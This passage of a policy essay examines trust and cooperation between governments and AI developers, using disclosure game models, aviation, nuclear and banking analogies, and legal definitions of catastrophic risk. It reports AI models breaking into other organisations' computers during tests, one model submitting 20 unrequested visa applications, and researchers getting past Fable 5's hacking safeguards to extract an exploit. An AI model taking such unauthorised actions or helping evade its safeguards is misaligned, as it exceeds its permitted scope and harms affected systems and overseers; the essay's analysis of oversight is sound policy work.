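These are mostly powers to stop or punish a company, and Maddox wrote that states also need to learn to build technology if they want to steer it.

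### When closeness is the danger

By 2025 Bremmer worried more about companies and the state combining their power than about companies escaping state control. He warned of "the fusion of state and tech power into a hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve the aims of a small technology elite. Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help Trump return to office, then received broad authority over the federal government while still running his companies.

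Bremmer fears surveillance in particular. Reports suggested that the government was combining confidential tax, immigration, health and Social Security records. He speculated that Musk's AI company might be training models on the combined data, but offered no evidence. Even so, an agency that holds every citizen's records and a company that can search them for patterns could together watch people in ways that neither could alone.

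Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad intentions. Suppose a testing agency has 30 specialists, most of whom used to work for the three companies it tests and may want to return. They rely on those companies for access to models and explanations of how the models work. After a few years, they may sincerely see the risks much as the companies do. Governments also want things from the companies that are unrelated to safety. Bradford (2026) describes technology firms as key actors for governments that want economic growth and protection for their geopolitical interests. A minister who counts on a developer for both will hesitate to fine it.

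The state can capture companies too. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* argues that the state "captures firms whose technology has become critical". According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024, and all had changed course within a year. Jacobin blames the lure of Pentagon money. The companies may have had other reasons, such as a changed view of foreign threats, but a company can lose a lot of revenue if its principles rule out a large customer.

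Critics also worry about whose harms count. The US testing center puts first the risks that matter to both security agencies and developers. But a model could pass every cyber, biological and chemical test and still help an employer dismiss workers unfairly or a parole board keep the wrong people in prison. Krasodomski and colleagues warn in their essays that models trained mostly on English text may serve speakers of other languages badly, and that biased data can make automated decisions unreliable. Sanders lists threats to "the jobs, privacy rights and mental health" of Americans. The people who suffer these harms don't usually have security clearances or attend the meetings where officials and executives decide what to test for.

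The journalist Spencer Ackerman also fears closeness between the state and the AI industry, but he wants the opposite remedy. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI "a deeply dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself within the Security State" and urges the American left to aim to expropriate it. To someone like Thierer, public ownership would only complete the merger of state and industry. The two sides disagree largely about whether voters could control the resulting institution.

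### What separation would require

Governments could regulate AI while staying separate from the companies that build it. Legislators could write general rules, courts could enforce them, and regulators could avoid shared projects, ownership stakes and private understandings with executives. Officials might have to wait several years before joining a company they had overseen. Governments could still buy AI models, but through open competition and on published terms.

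Supporters of separation assume that trust between officials and executives can be bad for everyone else. Officials and executives may trust each other completely because each side has learned that the other will keep its secrets. Some suspicion between a regulator and a developer is therefore good for citizens.

The case for separation would look weaker if close cooperation regularly produced results that embarrassed both partners, such as a joint test that delayed a profitable model the government wanted to use. It would also look weaker if testing bodies that worked closely with developers began to examine harms to workers and minorities as seriously as they examine cyberattacks. A serious accident that a regulator missed because it had kept its distance would also be evidence against separation.

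The best reply from those who favour cooperation is that early access lets officials find dangers before a model is released. Without it, British testers could not have found one model's biological-weapons weaknesses before its launch. A regulator without that access would have had to learn of the problem from the company or from an attack. Separation can limit regulatory capture, but it can also leave officials dependent on what companies choose to publish.

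Governments can also reduce the danger of closeness to companies by involving other groups. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted trade unions, scientists, ethicists and civil society groups to help states and companies make the rules. Such groups could help decide which harms a testing body examines, even if they could not see classified results. But they could do little about an agreement they had never read, so governments would also have to publish the parts that are not secret. The White House could begin by publishing those parts of its August testing framework.

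## Does trust have to come before cooperation?

People who want regulators and developers kept separate think some suspicion between them is healthy. But if cooperation depends on trust, suspicion is also risky, because a wary developer may not tell officials about a danger until someone gets hurt.

Some people think trust has to come before cooperation. A company won't hand its incident logs to an agency it expects to misuse them. No law or contract covers everything that might go wrong, so each side also needs some confidence in how the other will behave when something unforeseen happens.

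Others think that rules and checks can produce cooperation between parties who distrust each other, and that trust may follow later. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. The paper adds that such cooperation typically begins with sustained dialogue, which gives some support to those who would build trust first. But rivals can find a shared interest through dialogue without being willing to rely on each other's goodwill.

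### A developer that finds a danger

Suppose a developer discovers that its model logged in to a supplier's computers during a test, and nobody outside the company knows. The developer can report the incident to the government or hide it.

If the developer discloses the incident, the government helps with probability *p*, perhaps by tracing what the AI model did, and the developer gains *R*. Otherwise the government punishes the developer, and the developer loses *S*. If the developer conceals the incident, someone finds out with probability *q*, and the developer loses *L*. If nobody finds out, it loses nothing. Here, *p* measures how far the developer trusts the government.

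On average, disclosing is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*S*, and concealing is worth −*qL*. Disclosure therefore pays when

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*S* > −*qL*

Solving for *p* gives the least trust that the developer needs:

*p* > (*S* − *qL*) / (*R* + *S*)

This example uses invented numbers. In every row, the developer gains 3 from receiving help and loses 10 if it hides the incident and is caught.

| Situation | Cost of punishment after disclosure (*S*) | Chance of detection (*q*) | *p* must exceed |
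|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Some detection | 5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Better detection | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Milder punishment, no detection | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Milder punishment, a little detection | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A developer that sees a 40% chance of help from the government would lose 1.8 on average by disclosing. If concealment can't be detected, the developer loses nothing by concealing, so it stays silent. With a 30% chance of detection, it would lose 3 on average by concealing, so it discloses even though it thinks the government will probably punish it. Verification has replaced much of the trust that disclosure would otherwise need.

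The government can get the same effect by punishing honest reports less severely. Cutting the punishment from 5 to 1 lowers the required trust as much as a 30% chance of detection does. Workshop participants suggested this kind of legal protection, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

Verification can replace trust only for facts that a check might reveal. Inspectors could find the login in the supplier's records, but they might never learn that an engineer had warned managers about the problem months earlier. For that warning, *q* is close to zero, so the developer needs nearly as much trust to disclose it as it would without inspectors, and it may well report only the login.

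### What the model leaves out

In the model, the chance of detection is fixed, but in practice it depends on how inspectors work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any particular deficiency in one audit, and about 69% over three annual audits. Automating checks and examining the controls most likely to fail can both raise these chances cheaply.

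Inspectors may also look less carefully when penalties are high, because they expect companies to behave. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". In the standard theory, a larger penalty reduces inspection, while the rate of compliance depends only on the inspectors' incentives. In laboratory experiments described in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A government that announces huge fines and then cuts its inspectors' budget may therefore get less honesty than it expects.

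The model also leaves out rivals, who can learn from a public warning how far ahead a company is. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, competitors learned that such a model existed. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and can publish it or stay silent. A warning helps defenders prevent an accident, but it may also lead a rival to speed up its research. Advanced laboratories lose the most when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

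In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't see. About 31% of advanced laboratories now report the danger, either publicly or through the channel, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as it was without the channel.

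These numbers are invented as well, and the confidential channel in the example never leaks. The result still gives governments a good reason to offer private reporting alongside public warnings. Ding also finds that, beyond a certain point, a larger reward for public warnings provokes so much extra racing that the risk of an accident rises.

The disclosure model also assumes that the developer recognises the danger. A company that thinks its AI system's behaviour was harmless won't report it, however much it trusts the government or fears detection.

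### When both sides choose

In the disclosure model, the government's response is random, but real officials choose how to respond based on what they expect from developers. An agency that expects honest reports may hire engineers who can help with repairs, while one that expects concealment will hire investigators.

The table below gives invented payoffs for this situation, with the developer's first.

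| | Government helps | Government punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer conceals | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each can catch only a hare alone. If the developer and the government each expect the other to cooperate, cooperating is the best choice for both. If each expects the other not to, they get stuck with concealment and punishment, although both would prefer cooperation. The developer does better by sharing if it thinks the government is more than two-thirds likely to help. Each side needs only a good reason to expect the other's cooperation, not a threat, so people who say trust must come first are right about this game.

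Suppose that concealing something from a helpful government is worth 5 to the developer instead of 3, perhaps because secrecy protects its lead. Concealment is then the developer's better choice whatever the government does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust will make it share. A penalty that lowers the value of concealment by 1.5 restores the assurance game, and the developer will share if it thinks the government is more likely than not to help. If the penalty is above 2, the developer will share even if it doesn't trust the government.

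Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this reasoning to developers that could each invest properly in safety or cut corners to get ahead. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They find that a company is more likely to cooperate if:

- it is more confident that others will cooperate;
- it gains more when everyone cooperates;
- it loses less if it cooperates and others don't;
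- it gains less by exploiting others' caution;
- it loses more if nobody cooperates.

Only the first of these is trust. Governments can change the others through fines, liability and rewards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that when firms could settle into either good or bad practice, a law that sets minimum standards can prevent the bad outcome.

Askell and colleagues argue that trust and incentives reinforce each other. If a company knows that its rival would pay a heavy fine for recklessness, it can trust the rival more and feel safer being careful itself. Distrust can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiving an apparent breach, because it may have been a mistake.

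Cooperation is also usually easier when the parties expect to deal with each other again, because each can build a reputation and has reason to fear retaliation. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very quickly, developers may act more as if they will deal with each other only once. A company that expects an overwhelming lead next year has less reason to protect its reputation.

### Simulations of trust in regulation

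Researchers have also studied trust with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of working out the best move. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups. Users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

In this model, a developer does better by complying if the expected fine exceeds the cost of safety. The expected fine is the full fine multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce the rules. If the fine is 10, half of users adopt AI, and 30% of regulators enforce the rules, the expected fine is 1.5, so a developer will cheat if safety costs 2.

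In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing. Regulators who skimp on it do better, others copy them, and enforcement collapses however large the official fine is. Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators who catch unsafe developers, which produces some safe development and trust if AI isn't too risky for users. In the second, users check a regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI if the record is bad. Regulators are funded only when users adopt AI, so they have to enforce the rules. This works if enforcement isn't too expensive.

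Another simulation casts some doubt on the second remedy. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) used language models to play the three roles. Incentives led to effective regulation when users trusted fully, but cooperation could get worse when their trust was conditional. The results also depended on the language model, so it is unclear how well they apply to people.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In the paper's simulations, users deal with the same developer for ten rounds. Some always adopt the developer's product and some never do. Others check every round and stop using the product if they find it unsafe. Trusting users check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, and after that only a quarter of the time.

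The system can settle into three simple long-run outcomes: users avoid unsafe AI, users adopt unsafe AI, or users adopt safe AI. The last is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe. Once users trust developers enough to stop checking, only the penalty gives developers a reason to keep their AI safe.

How much it costs users to check on developers matters a great deal. In one set of simulations, a safe product was worth 4 to a user, safety cost the developer 0.5, and the penalty for cheating was only 0.1. When checks cost little, developers still chose safety, because users who caught them cheating would leave. When a check cost 0.5, developers swung between safe and unsafe behaviour. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

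Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments need both affordable checks and real penalties. However, their model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty and assumes that checking always reveals the truth to users. It also assumes that users can protect themselves by stopping use of an AI system, but a government that stops using a dangerous system is still exposed to it if other people keep using it.

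### Confidential reports in aviation

Real industries offer a harder test than simulations. If trust has to come first, cooperation should begin between parties who already trust each other. If rules can produce cooperation without prior trust, wary parties should start to cooperate once the rules change, and trust should grow afterwards. The best-known examples may make such schemes look more successful than they are, since people tend to forget the ones that failed early.

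In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too soon on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such mistakes but realised that they would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System from April 1976. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* also credits a committee of pilots' unions and other industry groups, which helped design the system and persuaded their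 members to use it.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must be inadvertent and can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details from each report and destroys the original.

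In the disclosure model, the waiver reduces punishment, and NASA's independence raises the chance of a helpful response. The FAA's enforcement matters too, because the waiver would give people little reason to report if the FAA never caught anyone.

Pilots were sceptical of the system at first, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023, when the total passed two million. By the end of that year, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that warns pilots off a stretch of pavement, because the mark could be hard to see in bad weather.

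The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports. The director also said the reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential tasks at critical moments of a flight.

This record suggests that trust can follow well-designed rules. The number of reports is an imperfect measure of trust, since it also depends on how many people fly and how easy it is to file a report. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. The reporting system can't correct hazards, so its alerts help only if someone else acts on them.

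NASA's system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could probably guess whose model an anonymous report described. The waiver also excludes accidents and crimes, so the break-ins of summer 2026 might not have qualified under similar terms. A system for near misses, or one for individual engineers, would be a closer match.

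The United States also lacks an obvious equivalent of NASA for AI. The US testing centre can't fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which required export licences for some of Anthropic's models in June. Developers could run reporting programmes themselves, but NASA warns that airlines' internal programmes can suffer when a company worries about legal liability or hides facts that make it look bad.

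### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants and spread good practice. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities. INPO gives its assessment to the plant's owner in confidence, and a poor rating can raise the plant's insurance costs.

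Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though INPO wasn't the only reason, since regulators also tightened their rules and utilities improved their equipment and training. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

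At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company replaced its senior managers.

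Nuclear utilities had less reason than AI developers do to hide things from one another. Most sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so an engineer from another utility could walk through the control room without threatening the business. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. A scandal at one developer might also send customers to its rivals, whereas the utilities expected a scandal at one of them to hurt them all.

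Nuclear inspectors also knew much more about what a well-run plant looked like. The White House Accord calls for AI companies to police themselves in a somewhat similar way, but without an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Britain's tests of Huawei equipment

Britain set up its checks on Huawei because it did not trust the company. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied equipment for British telephone and internet networks, and officials feared that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei paid for the centre, whose staff held British security clearances and examined the company's source code for weaknesses. From 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the centre and reported on its work every year.

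The centre found serious faults. In 2018 the board said that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. A year later, it reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had raised. Staff also had trouble confirming that the code they examined matched the code running in British networks. British officials blamed the faults on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

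In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until 2027 to remove the equipment they already had. The immediate reason was a new round of American sanctions, which would force Huawei to find other chips, making its products harder to assess.

The Huawei centre is good evidence that cooperation can begin without trust, since the two sides worked together for a decade. It also shows that checks may reveal good reasons for distrust. The staff could judge Huawei's ability by reading its code, but they could not learn from any inspection whether the company would obey Beijing in a future crisis.

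Britain could turn to Ericsson or Nokia when it lost confidence in Huawei. Few companies supply the most capable AI, and nearly all of them are outside Britain. Testers also can't read an AI model the way engineers read source code, because the model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

It should be easier to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint from the model's files, and this fingerprint will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. But it wouldn't cover the filters, instructions and tools the developer adds around the model, which can make it safer or more dangerous.

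### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to examiners who work inside banks. American regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks to read internal records and question employees. The law gives examiners this access, so a bank can't send them away after an unwelcome finding, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by agreement.

Examiners with access can still find problems that nobody fixes. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. In the disclosure model's terms, the chance of detection was high, but the consequences for the bank were too weak. METR can publish its conclusions, which bank examiners generally can't, but it has no power to order a company to fix a problem.

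## Can governments and companies agree on the threats?

Unlike bank examiners and bankers, who both know what a failed bank looks like, governments and AI developers often lack a shared picture of what they are trying to prevent. They agree most readily about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, and much less about mass persuasion, social harms such as discrimination, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Even when they agree that something is dangerous, they may disagree about how much is too much, as they did over hacking in June 2026.

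### What experts fear

The International AI Safety Report is a broad survey of what scientists know about these dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. It notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it.

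Within months, several developers' models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. As far as the public knows, the developers could still switch those models off, so this wasn't loss of control in the report's sense. But evidence like this might change the minds of experts who had thought the danger remote.

Researchers' worries are broader than the official lists of threats. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

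Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied to the survey, and they answered in 2023, so the exact percentages don't mean much now. But the respondents ranked false information above engineered viruses as a threat, while the US testing center's official description mentions biosecurity and leaves out false information.

Governments have practical reasons to put cyberattacks and weapons ahead of political manipulation. Every large state already has people whose job is to stop cyberattacks and weapons programmes, and testers can measure whether a model helps with either. Few politicians would oppose keeping pathogens from terrorists, but they disagree bitterly about which political messages count as manipulation.

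### What American and Chinese documents share

The same pattern appears between rival states. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. Most came from governments and 16 from companies. The researchers found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable AI systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy.

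Among dangerous capabilities, the two countries came closest to agreeing on weapons and hacking. Official documents in both countries mentioned malware and chemical or biological weapons, though a Chinese standards committee removed its mention of these weapons from a later draft. American companies wrote much more about persuasion than Chinese companies did. But Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public, so they may come to see persuasion by AI as a threat too. Some Chinese documents discussed models that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents did so far more often.

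Even on chemical weapons, the United States and China asked different questions. American officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than the internet already could. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. A test for forbidden content could fail a model for reciting a textbook passage about a nerve agent, which wouldn't give anyone much help, yet pass a model that could help a chemist fix a failed reaction.

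The documents predate Trump's return to office, and the researchers relied on discussion rather than a formal measure of how consistently they classified passages. Later developments suggest somewhat more agreement. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and uncontrolled AI systems as four risks that nobody disputes. This overstates the agreement, since the piece also describes the last risk as the most debated.

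The same piece reports that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol between the United States and China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Terrorists are an easy subject for the two governments because neither has to discuss its own hackers. But the United States also fears China's cyber capabilities, and the two governments are unlikely to share much evidence about what each might do to the other.

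### From "safety" to "security"

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration took a broad view of safety, recognising risks to human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Some observers still found the summit too narrow. In *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, Andrijanič and Lawler (2023) called for future summits to pay more attention to disinformation and biased algorithms.

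British and American officials did the opposite. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That month the British government renamed its institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

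Bias and misinformation were the threats most clearly dropped. Loss of control is harder to classify, because officials kept working on it under the new names. In July 2025 UK AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. The White House Accord of September 2026 also promises controls against models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. American policy therefore still covered loss of control, but mostly as a computer security problem.

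This narrowing has some advantages, since a testing center with $10 million a year can't examine every harm AI might do but can usefully check whether a model writes working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But people who work in security usually look for an enemy, such as a spy or a thief. They may pay less attention to a model that misuses a public website with no enemy behind it, or to a hiring system that quietly rejects older applicants.

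Days after the June 2026 order on frontier models, officials reportedly told the US testing center to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If so, the public may be able to learn less about which threats worry the government, and developers would have fewer examples of what those threats are.

### How the definitions differ

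Laws have had to define the threats more precisely than summit declarations do. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the number of victims and how the harm occurs. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final act largely follows California's wording. Anthropic's draft federal bill also uses California's figures of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

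Developers set thresholds of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is a useful comparison because it puts numbers on "severe harm".

| | Kinds of danger | How severe |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades its developer's or user's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
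| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, "systemic risk" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society | A significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed number |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
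| US test for covered frontier models | Advanced cyber capabilities only | Classified |

Under California law, a model that could help someone kill 500 people would pose a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have to address that risk even though the harm falls below its own threshold. But OpenAI's engineers and a state official could use "catastrophic" in a meeting to mean disasters of very different sizes.

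The European definition is the broadest, and the only one here that clearly covers manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. It sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator can act on harm that affects millions of people slightly, which California's casualty threshold for a single incident would not cover. But without a threshold, developers have more trouble predicting which risks the regulator will consider systemic.

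Developers also disagree with one another. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

Most company frameworks are also vague about how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Plans for reducing the risk of losing control of a model often amounted to research questions.

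These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a developer may take more care than its document suggests. But an official who has only the document can't predict at what point the company would stop a release.

State laws define the threat as a harm, such as 50 casualties, while the classified test and most company thresholds define it as a capability, such as skill at hacking. To judge whether a capability would lead to such a harm, someone has to estimate who would use it and how much damage they would do. The evidence for that estimate is split between governments and companies.

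### Would 20 false visa applications count?

During tests, one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications, one in May 2026 and 19 in August, through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any of the department's systems, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

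| Rule | Would Anthropic have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody died or was injured, and the model doesn't appear to have deceived Anthropic in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | It largely follows California's definitions |
| EU AI Act | Probably not as a "serious incident" | No serious harm to people, property or the environment, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no clear breach of fundamental rights |
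| US test for covered frontier models | No | The test measures capability and does not require incident reports |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Yes, if it is binding | It covers incidents involving companies' models, and this was one of the incidents behind it |

California's definition of a reportable incident has four parts. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Two others cover stolen models and loss of control, but only when they result in death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had found that the model hid the visa forms from its monitors, the company would have found it harder to decide whether the incident was reportable.

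The incident would more likely have been reportable under the first version of New York's bill, which covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A lawyer could still argue that the visa forms gave no such evidence. In Europe, the AI Office could ask Anthropic about the forms when examining how the company manages loss of control, even if the company had no duty to report the incident.

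None of the three laws clearly requires a report about these forms, although such a report would help show how well developers control their models. Lawmakers had in mind disasters and models that deceive their developers, but this model filled out forms that nobody seems to have wanted. A rule requiring reports of near misses would cover more cases like this, but officials would then have to decide how serious an incident must be to require a report.

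### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Every definition compared above lists hacking as a threat, yet hacking caused the most serious dispute so far between the US government and a developer over a model's release. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, so they could find flaws in their own software.

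According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed, because no developer knew how to prevent them all.

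Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also maintains the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, since the two sides may have accepted that some jailbreaks would turn up without agreeing which kind would be bad enough to withdraw the model.

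Officials already had doubts about Anthropic, apart from its dispute with the Pentagon. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

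Then researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

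Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone the night the letter arrived.

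The government didn't publish the order or explain its legal basis. Lawyers had to infer from press reports that the Commerce Department had used its power to notify a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often used this power for chip exports to China, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Because the order was secret, other developers couldn't tell which feature of their own models might lead to a similar one.

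### Was the flaw minor?

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the Amazon researchers had mostly asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were simple and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit.

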